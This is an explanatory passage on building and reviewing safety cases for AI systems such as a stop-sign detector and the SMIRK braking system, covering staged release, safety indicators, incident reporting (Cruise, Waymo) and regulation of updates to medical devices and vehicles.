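A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. An argument needs context, such as the software version and roads it applies to, and it usually relies on assumptions that nobody has proved.

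A safety case can run to several hundred pages, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes, and a missing step is easy to overlook in that much prose. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

| Element | Shape | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how smaller goals support a larger one |
| Solution | Circle | Points to a piece of evidence |
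| Context | Rounded box | Defines the terms and limits of a goal |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | States what the argument takes for granted |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Gives the reason for a choice |

### One branch for a stop-sign detector

AMLAS, the York method, provides a reusable GSN pattern for each of its six stages, with blanks for the system's details. The branch below fills in some of those blanks for the stop-sign detector. The labels come from Paterson and colleagues, and the test result is invented.

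| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 | Goal | The detector satisfies its safety requirements on British roads |
| C1.4 | Context | The detector's three requirements, on missed signs, false detections and position |
| A1.1 | Assumption | The car's safety analysis identified the right requirements |
| S1.1 | Strategy | Argue separately about developing the detector and installing it |
| G2.1 | Goal | The developed model satisfies the requirements |
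| G2.4 | Goal | The model's mean average precision (mAP) is at least 0.90 |
| G5.3 | Goal | The model achieves this on the verification data |
| Sn5.2 | Solution | Test report: mAP of 0.93 on 10,000 images |

The branch also depends on goals beside it. G2.3 states that the mAP requirement is a valid translation of the three requirements in C1.4. G5.6 states that the test computer adequately represents the car's computer, and G5.9 states that the test data are good enough to check what the requirement was meant to achieve.

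### Attacking the branch

A reviewer can start at the bottom and ask whether the test report supports the top claim. It supports G5.3 but says little about G1.1, because the mAP can hide a detector that never sees one sign in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the "measured claim", which describes what the test found, from the "useful claim", which describes what that result means for safety. They suggest judging the step between them with measures such as

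log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the useful claim. Suppose the detector misses either one sign in 5,000, which is acceptable, or one in 20. Both versions would almost always pass the mAP test, so the ratio is about 1, its logarithm is about 0, and passing tells the reviewer nothing about which version the team has. A test on 60 separate signs with no misses is much more informative. The good detector would pass it 99 per cent of the time and the bad one 5 per cent, so a reviewer who began with even odds would end about 95 per cent confident in the detector.

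The report may also describe the wrong model if the team tested the detector before converting it for the car's computer and did not retest it afterwards.

A1.1 is easy to challenge because the pattern includes no evidence for it. The reviewer should ask who checked the assumption and what would make it false. For example, the safety analysis may have left out the stop signs that road workers hold. Paterson and colleagues report a real case from a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, its users found hazards that the designers had not identified, including cases where the diagnosis was correct but the tissue was incompletely marked.

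Other doubts remain even after the team has answered them. If a reviewer asks whether the labels omit half-hidden signs, the team might reply that it trained its labellers. Training the labellers makes good labels more likely, but only checking the labels can show that they are correct.

### Defeaters and confidence

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced Bloomfield and Rushby's method for recording such doubts, which they call "defeaters", as part of the case. A defeater can target any claim, argument or piece of evidence, and the team must either refute it with an argument of its own or accept it as a residual risk.

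| Defeater | Target | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels omit half-hidden signs | G5.9 | An independent team relabelled 1,500 random signs and found no omissions | Refuted, to about one in 500 |
| The tests used a different version of the model | G5.6 | The team repeated them on the car's computer | Refuted |
| The safety analysis left out handheld signs | A1.1 | None yet | Open, so the car must avoid roadworks |

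Refuted defeaters stay in the record, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the team answered it. The method also requires each claim to follow logically from the claims beneath it. If a team argues that a car is safe because the team has dealt with each of twelve hazards, it must add a "side-claim" that there are no other hazards, which a reviewer can challenge.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All used some form of review, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. One participant's company had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, and about 12 were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how much a series of ordinary safety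 cases can miss. Participants also complained that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters.

Judging confidence in the whole case is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby examine whether the logic holds, how probable the claims are, how well the case has survived challenge, and how serious the remaining doubts are. A cautious way to estimate a claim's probability is to add up the doubts about its subclaims. If a claim needs ten subclaims and the team is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 per cent.

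Only two of the 19 practitioners had used numerical methods on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of them. One method needs at least three numbers for every element in the diagram, or about 1,500 for a case with 500 elements, and most would be guesses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0 mainly because its numbers may help to compare options, even if they cannot give a reliable absolute probability. A team can use such numbers to decide which doubt to investigate next, but should not use them to tell a regulator that its case is 97 per cent certain.

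### A published case: SMIRK

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned component of an emergency braking system, along with the code and data. The system, SMIRK, exists only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images unlike the training data, so the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

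The conditions are very easy. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 of the documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS calls for. Some of the results on the verification data are below.

| Measure | Limit in the written requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
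| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues' system does not meet all of its written requirements, although they conclude that it does. Under the written requirement, 99 per cent of sequences must pass, but in their results table they allow 3 per cent to fail. By the written limits, the network alone produces too many false detections, and adding the anomaly detector causes too many failed sequences.

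Their figures also show that the anomaly detector raised the number of missed images of men from 54 to 2,600, but of women only from 74 to 87. The case's log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and weak anomaly detection at close range, but not this difference. A reviewer should ask why the detector treated so many of the simulated men as anomalies.

The case also leaves out deliberate attacks, bad weather, and people sitting or lying on the road. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature, so the tests provide little evidence about real radar. In 25 test scenarios with pedestrians, the car braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. Three of the authors then decided at a meeting that the main requirement tests had passed. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They published their numbers, which let outsiders find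 gaps that their own review had missed.

### Independent assessment and the release decision

An assessor needs more than the finished diagram. A reader has to compare the requirements with the results to find the mismatch in SMIRK, for example. Assessors should also see the hazard analysis, test logs, exact software versions and full list of defeaters, and be able to run their own tests. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. Approved cases would go into a registry, where oversight bodies could compare versions.

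The assessor's independence depends partly on who pays. Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues write in *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II* that NASA's programme for independently checking mission software is technically, managerially and financially independent. It reports to the agency's safety office. A company that hires its own assessor creates a conflict of interest, because an assessor who objects may lose the next contract. The company can reduce this conflict by agreeing the fee in advance, having the assessor report to the board instead of the project manager, and sending the regulator the unedited report.

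A named person outside the development team should make the release decision, with the power to approve the system, restrict its use or reject it. Bloomfield and Rushby advise considering how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the company could reverse it. They also recommend a short "sentencing statement" that tells users why the system is safe and where and how they may use it. For the stop-sign car, it might include: "Version 4.2 may drive on the listed roads in daylight. It must avoid roadworks, because nobody has tested handheld signs. This approval ends if the model, camera or computer changes." The record should also include the assessor's objections and the reasons for overruling any of them.

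### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that did not use AI. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had not dealt properly with the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. They left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser supported the case without checking the work properly.

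Critics see this as a weakness of the method itself. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Bloomfield and Rushby, leading advocates of safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Most of it consists of worked examples and practitioners' accounts, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed, 12 gave compliance as a reason for writing a safety case, and only six had used an assessment of confidence to help decide whether to deploy a system.

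The usual alternative to a safety case is a prescriptive checklist. Paterson and colleagues argue that a new technology has no established practice to write down, and that designs vary too much for one list. For example, a checklist for ordinary software might demand full test coverage, which a neural network can reach with a single image. That result would satisfy the checklist but prove nothing useful. A safety case would require the team to explain what the result proves.

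The defence of safety cases is stronger for learned components, but only if someone is assigned to challenge the case. The people who already believed the Nimrod was safe could have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. Checklists are still useful for finding omissions, and several of the practitioners used UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, in this way. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more focused on risk, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

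### Arguments written or reviewed by language models

Writing and checking hundreds of pages is expensive, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argue for this approach because safety arguments are often large, informal and full of errors, and a model can analyse them cheaply.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a review for NASA, covers 14 works on using LLMs in this way. Eight described a test of how well it worked. Some tested the model's knowledge of notation with questions whose answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and its answers fully matched more than half of the defeaters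 that people had listed. But the examples were small, and they were older than the models, so they may have been in the training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the method works for a full safety case.

*LLMs as Judges* instead tested models as reviewers, prompting them with review criteria that had been turned into formal rules. It found that people still had to refine the resulting reviews.

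Newer models would probably do better than the ones in these studies, but Graydon and Lehman's main objection does not depend on the model's skill. Engineers learn about a system's weaknesses by working out the argument, and an engineer who only approves a fluent draft may never do that thinking. Nobody has measured how well people supervise this kind of work. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, nevertheless expects the burden of proof to shift, so that engineers who must now justify using AI for this work may in future have to justify not using it.

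Some uses of language models are safer than others. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logic program to analyse the meaning of a case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe using a language model to translate the claims into a form that such a program can check for contradictions. A wrong translation could still hide a contradiction, so people need to check a sample of the translations. Asking a model to search for defeaters is also fairly low-risk, provided people have made their own list first. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, whereas a persuasive but wrong argument for safety could put a dangerous car on the road.

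## Releasing in stages, monitoring and responding to incidents

Even a well-reviewed safety case can depend on an assumption that turns out to be false once the system is in use. A careful operator therefore releases the system in stages, so that mistakes show up while they can affect only a few people.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model processes live data beside the existing process, and nobody acts on its output | The finished version has passed its tests, and the release decision allows this use |
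| Local check | The team compares the recorded outputs with what actually happened at this site | The silent run has produced the number of cases fixed in advance |
| Limited use | A few vehicles or one hospital ward use the system under extra supervision | The local results meet every limit, and staff have practised switching the system off |
| Expansion | The operator adds vehicles, roads or wards a few at a time | The previous step has lasted the agreed time within its limits, and the team has explained every serious incident |

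For the shuttle, silent running means driving the hospital route in shadow mode. Limited use might then involve two shuttles running in daylight, each with an attendant, for a total of about 2,000 hours over three months. In that time, a fault that occurs once every 100 hours would appear about 20 times, but a hazardous detector failure that occurs once every 10,000 hours would have only an 18 per cent chance of appearing. Limited use is likely to expose common problems, but the company has to keep looking for rare ones after it expands the service.

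Operators can release software updates in stages too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo gradually installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. Twelve days is long enough to notice that new software keeps freezing, but probably too short to find a rare driving error.

### The sepsis model that nobody checked locally

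The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases shows what can happen when hospitals skip the local check. Epic, the American health-records company that built it, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia networks, where guessing scores 0.5. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside check in which the model scored 0.63.

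A much smaller check would have exposed the problem. About 7 per cent of the Michigan hospital stays involved sepsis, so a hospital with 1,000 stays a month would see about 100 cases in six weeks. With that many cases, a measured score of 0.63 has a margin of error of about 0.06, which is small enough to rule out 0.76. The hospital could have run the model silently for those six weeks, so its doctors would have seen no false alerts.

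Later studies found that the model's score depended on the hospital and on when the model made its prediction. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues reported scores from roughly 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one American network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured a score of 0.87 using predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection.

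However, a weak model can still be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists. With the alerts, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without them. Epic has since revised the model and recommends that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. A local check should therefore cover how early the alerts come and what staff do with them, as well as the model's accuracy.

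### Choosing indicators and setting an alarm

After release, the team needs to check whether the claims in its safety case are still true, using safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds. Each indicator should be tied to a particular claim, so that when an indicator crosses its threshold, the team knows which part of the argument may have failed.

| Claim about the shuttle | Indicator | Threshold for action |
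|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses a pedestrian in the shuttle's path | Times the separate emergency brake acts for a pedestrian the detector had not reported | 10 in three months |
| The shuttle rarely stops without a reason | Hard stops with nothing in the way | More than 1 per 100 hours |
| The shuttle stays within its operational design domain | Minutes driven while a weather station records more than 10 mm of rain per hour | Any |
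| Remote assistants answer in time | Share of requests that wait more than three minutes | 5 per cent |

The first indicator in the table counts dangerous errors that another part of the system corrected, which happen often enough to measure. Deaths would be a poor indicator because the company's limit allows its fleet only one in 50 years.

The company expects one hazardous detector failure per 10,000 hours, and the full fleet runs for 50,000 hours every three months. If the emergency brake catches nearly all of these failures, it should act about five times in that period. The actual number will vary by chance. If the failures are independent, the probability of reaching a threshold of 10 is

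P(alarm) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ ÷ k!, for k from 0 to 9,

where λ is the average number of failures in three months. The table gives the result for this threshold and two others.

| Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm at the expected rate (λ = 5) | If the rate doubles (λ = 10) | If it triples (λ = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

With a threshold of 10, the company would get a false alarm about once in eight years. But if the detector became twice as dangerous, the company would have a 21 per cent chance of no alarm in the first six months. A threshold of 8 would be better if investigating a false alarm takes only a few days. The team also has to consider all its indicators together, because with 20 independent indicators, each with a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm in any three months, it would get at least one false alarm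 in almost half of all three-month periods.

A very low count can also be a warning. At the expected rate, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the brake would not act at all in three months, so a count of zero may mean the brake's own sensor has stopped working.

### When the right answer arrives late or never

These indicators work because it becomes clear within seconds that the shuttle's detector missed someone. A hospital may not know for days whether a patient had sepsis, and a screening clinic may wait years to learn that it missed a cancer. Meanwhile, the team can look for distribution shift by comparing the data the system receives in service with the data used to develop it.

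One common measure is the population stability index. The team sorts the data into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where pᵢ is group i's share of the development data and qᵢ is its share in service. Suppose 20 per cent of the development images showed wet roads, but 40 per cent of images in service do. The index is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.20. Many teams investigate anything above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a large change.

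The index measures how much the data has changed, not whether the model makes more mistakes. A shift to wet roads does no harm if the detector works equally well on them. A more dangerous change can go unnoticed. If the share of images showing wheelchair users rose from one in 2,000 to one in 500, perhaps because a clinic had opened on the route, the index would be only about 0.002. The team should therefore track rare but important groups separately.

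The model's outputs can also reveal a change. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert at 24 American hospitals rose from 9 to 21 per cent as the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020. Any hospital could have seen such a rise without knowing which alerts were correct, but it would still have needed to find out whether the model had become less accurate or the patients were sicker.

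To measure accuracy, reviewers have to work out the right answer for a random sample of cases. The sample must include patients without alerts, or the review won't find the cases the model missed. At Michigan, about 5 per cent of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, so a review of 200 such stays would have found about 11 missed cases.

Sometimes acting on a model's output makes it impossible to tell whether the output was correct. If a doctor treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Silent running avoids this because nobody acts on the alerts, so the hospital should keep those results as a baseline. The shuttle company can compare the detector with lidar, but if both miss a pedestrian, there is no record of the miss unless someone reports it.

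### What companies have to report

Companies also have legal duties to report serious incidents, which differ between industries and countries.

| Product and place | What the manufacturer or provider reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, United States | Serious crashes, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment | 5 days, with lesser crashes in a monthly report |
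| Medical devices, United States | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act urgently to prevent serious harm |
| Medical devices, EU | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| High-risk AI systems, EU | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

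The reporting duty in the last row comes from the AI Act. In practice, it should begin when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, which is December 2027 for critical infrastructure. Makers of medical devices will mostly continue to report under medical device law, and car makers under vehicle rules.

These reports leave out much of what an analyst needs. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one about a Waymo car on an Arizona freeway. It gives the weather, the type of road and whether the car was within its operational design domain, but lists the severity of any injury as unknown. American crash reports also don't include how many miles the company's fleet drove. Ten crashes in a month would be alarming for a fleet that drove 100,000 miles and unremarkable for one that drove 20 million. Similarly, reports on medical devices don't show how many patients the device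 was used on.

Incident reports often leave out dangerous events that hurt nobody. For example, the American crash-reporting rule does not cover a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything. Doctors may also fail to recognise a missed diagnosis as a fault in the software. A regulator that wants early warnings should therefore ask for data on near misses and mileage as well as crashes.

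### How Cruise lost its regulators' trust

When an incident happens, the operator should first save the vehicle's data and prevent a repeat, which may mean stopping the whole fleet. It then has to tell the authorities what it knows, including the worst facts. Cruise did not tell them everything it knew after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play the full video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had not shown it the dragging, while Cruise insisted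 it had played the whole video. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. In December 2024, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

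Cruise could have fixed the cause of the dragging with new software, but it had given regulators reason to doubt anything it said about the fix. An operator can reduce the risk of losing regulators' trust by having an engineer who has seen the vehicle's data check every statement before it goes out. The first report should plainly state the most serious known harm and list what the company does not yet know.

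### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, a problem with Waymo's cars came back after the company had reported and repaired it. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway work zone. Five more entries followed on 19 April. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

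On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes with active construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who described the car going through cones and swerving around trucks while police sirens sounded. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

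Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. In the first version of the report, which NHTSA dates 17 June and which covered 3,871 cars, Waymo promised a remedy. The July version described the remedy as new software that recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

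All the cars had the new software by 29 June. According to the recall report, the return to freeways began on 25 June, but MyNewsLA dates it to late July. Barmann's article of 30 July said Bay Area service would resume within days, so Waymo may have returned to different regions at different times.

Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published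 on 17 November, says they happened "last week", which fits the three incidents on 9 November better.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all California freeways. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment, despite the corrections made after May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

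Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports that Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so the company in effect returned to an earlier stage of release.

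On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers says cover its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns hand signals from police and emergency workers. The hand-signal recall followed a collision that happened after an officer directing a Waymo was briefly hidden from the car. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no final fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

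Waymo emphasised that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV saw a recurring problem that an earlier fix had not solved. The DMV's view is better supported, because Waymo's filings describe 24 incidents between April and November. Waymo might still be right that they were rare per freeway mile, but driving through a lane where people are working is unacceptable even at a low rate. Waymo's good overall crash record doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the main comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways.

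The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, probably because one car after another mishandled the same closure, so a company should not treat such events as independent. An alarm based on monthly totals would be too slow. A better rule would reroute all other cars around a closure as soon as one car entered it.

The number of days with an entry also gives a rough idea of how much driving Waymo needs before it can rely on a fix. Entries occurred on three of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. With the same amount of freeway driving per day, the zero-failure rule would require about 38 days without an entry to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 380 to show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Waymo can't collect that evidence while its driverless cars are off the freeways, so its case for returning will have to depend mainly on supervised driving,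 simulation and tests in staged closures, including layouts its engineers have not used to develop the fix.

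## Changing, repairing and retiring a system in service

A repair produces a new version of the system, which may be worse than the old one in some ways. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses too many wheelchair users, so the developers retrain it with 3,000 more images of them. Retraining changes the network's behaviour on all inputs, so the new detector may miss more cyclists, children or people in the rain.

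Ordinary training does not prevent such losses, because it reduces the average loss over the whole training set. Suppose every image starts with the same loss, and 2 per cent of the images show rain at night. A change that raises the loss by 30 per cent on those images and cuts it by 1 per cent on the others still lowers the average. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the old images in the training set or freezing part of the network, but they can only find out whether this has worked by testing the system.

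### Six steps for a change

1. Describe what will differ in the data, code, settings and hardware, and what should improve. If a release contains several changes, the team may not be able to tell which one caused a new problem.
2. Go through the safety case and mark every claim that the change could make false. Engineers call this change impact analysis. Retraining the detector affects every claim about its accuracy, and also claims about parts that depend on it, such as a monitor trained on the old version's mistakes.
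3. Repeat the tests behind the marked claims.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, and examine those where they differ.
5. Install the new version on a few vehicles while the rest keep the old one, so that both meet the same weather and traffic.
6. Keep the old version ready to reinstall, and decide beforehand what result would bring it back. The team should practise this, because the old version may not work with a new map or camera.

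Software can enforce some of these steps. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such tools. Some of the tools automatically block an update that misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of where its data came from. Many of the studies only propose a design or prototype, and fewer test one in realistic conditions. An automatic check applies only the thresholds it has been given, so the following update would pass a limit on the average error.

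### When the average improves and the risk rises

The shuttle team runs both versions of the detector on the same 10,000 pedestrians in its verification data.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 7,000 | 140 | 84 |
| Day, rain | 1,500 | 45 | 36 |
| Night, dry | 1,200 | 36 | 30 |
| Night, rain | 300 | 9 | 24 |
| All | 10,000 | 230 | 174 |

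The new version misses 24 per cent fewer people overall, but its miss rate at night in the rain rises from 3 to 8 per cent.

Because both versions saw the same people, the team can check whether the new version's worse result could be due to chance. Suppose both missed the same six people at night in the rain. That leaves 18 people whom only the new version missed and three whom only the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 21 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either version, and a result at least this bad for the new one would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

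A miss at night in the rain is also more dangerous, because the shuttle takes longer to stop and rain weakens the lidar that backs up the detector. If such a miss is ten times as likely to injure someone, the weighted total is 221 + 9 × 10 = 311 for the old version and 150 + 24 × 10 = 390 for the new one. The update would raise the risk of injury by about 25 per cent.

A trial on a few vehicles would probably not reveal this. Five shuttles drive about 1,500 hours in a month, and if 3 per cent of that is at night in the rain, the trial includes only about 45 hours in those conditions. The team could retrain the detector again, stop running at night in the rain, or use the old version in those conditions. For the last option, the team would need a reliable rain sensor and would have to maintain two detectors.

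### Approving changes in advance

A medical device maker in the United States often needs a new FDA submission before significantly changing a device. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes when it first authorises the device, and the maker can introduce them later without another submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts.

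*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, an update to Fibresolve that its maker, IMVARIA, developed under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears.

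| Part of the plan | What it contains | Fibresolve example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker may make | Use age, sex and a breathing measurement as well as the scan |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and introduce them | Test on patients kept out of training; require sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and neither more than 10 percentage points below the original version |
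| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | A likely risk is a missing breathing measurement, in which case the software uses the original scan-only model |

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the percentages imply that the new version was right in eight of those cases and the old one in two. That difference could be luck, but the plan required only that the new version not be much worse.

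The comparison was with the version the FDA originally authorised. This is a valuable safeguard, because updates that were each slightly worse than the last could otherwise add up to a large loss of performance. However, a margin of 10 points is generous for software that finds fewer than half the patients with the disease. The scans also came from patients recruited between 2005 and 2018, so the test may not represent the newest scanners. If IMVARIA used the same 300 patients' scans to choose each later update, those scans would no longer provide an independent test.

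A plan does not allow a device to learn by itself, take on a new medical use or replace its model without limits, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A plan also helps only with changes the maker foresaw, and many repairs respond to unexpected problems.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. EU medical device law has no provision for predefined changes yet, though a proposed reform would add one. For now, the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices whose models never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device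 Regulation*.

Few AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Of those plans, 72 per cent covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how to notify users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher count of 28 out of 168 devices for 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* gives 30 out of 295 for 2025. Those two years total 58 plans, more than the 43 reported for all three years, perhaps because the researchers searched different documents. Even at the highest rate, five out of six devices had no plan. None of these figures measures how many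 makers have used a plan to change a device.

### Updates to cars and aircraft

Vehicle rules focus more on the manufacturer's process. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. They must check whether each update affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, contact the authorities before releasing it. If an installation fails, for example because the download was interrupted, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse.

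American manufacturers don't need approval for an update. If the update corrects a safety defect, they must report it as a recall, but they can install it before reporting it.

European aviation law divides design changes into minor and major ones, mainly by whether they appreciably affect the aircraft's airworthiness. A company with the right approval can approve minor changes itself, while EASA approves most major ones. Retraining a network with a safety function would be hard to classify as minor, because nobody knows its effects until the tests are complete.

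The aviation approach is the safest for rare, high-stakes changes, but it could delay an urgent repair. The American approach to cars allows quick repairs, but the regulator may have to judge a remedy that cars on the road are already using.

### Waymo and the school buses

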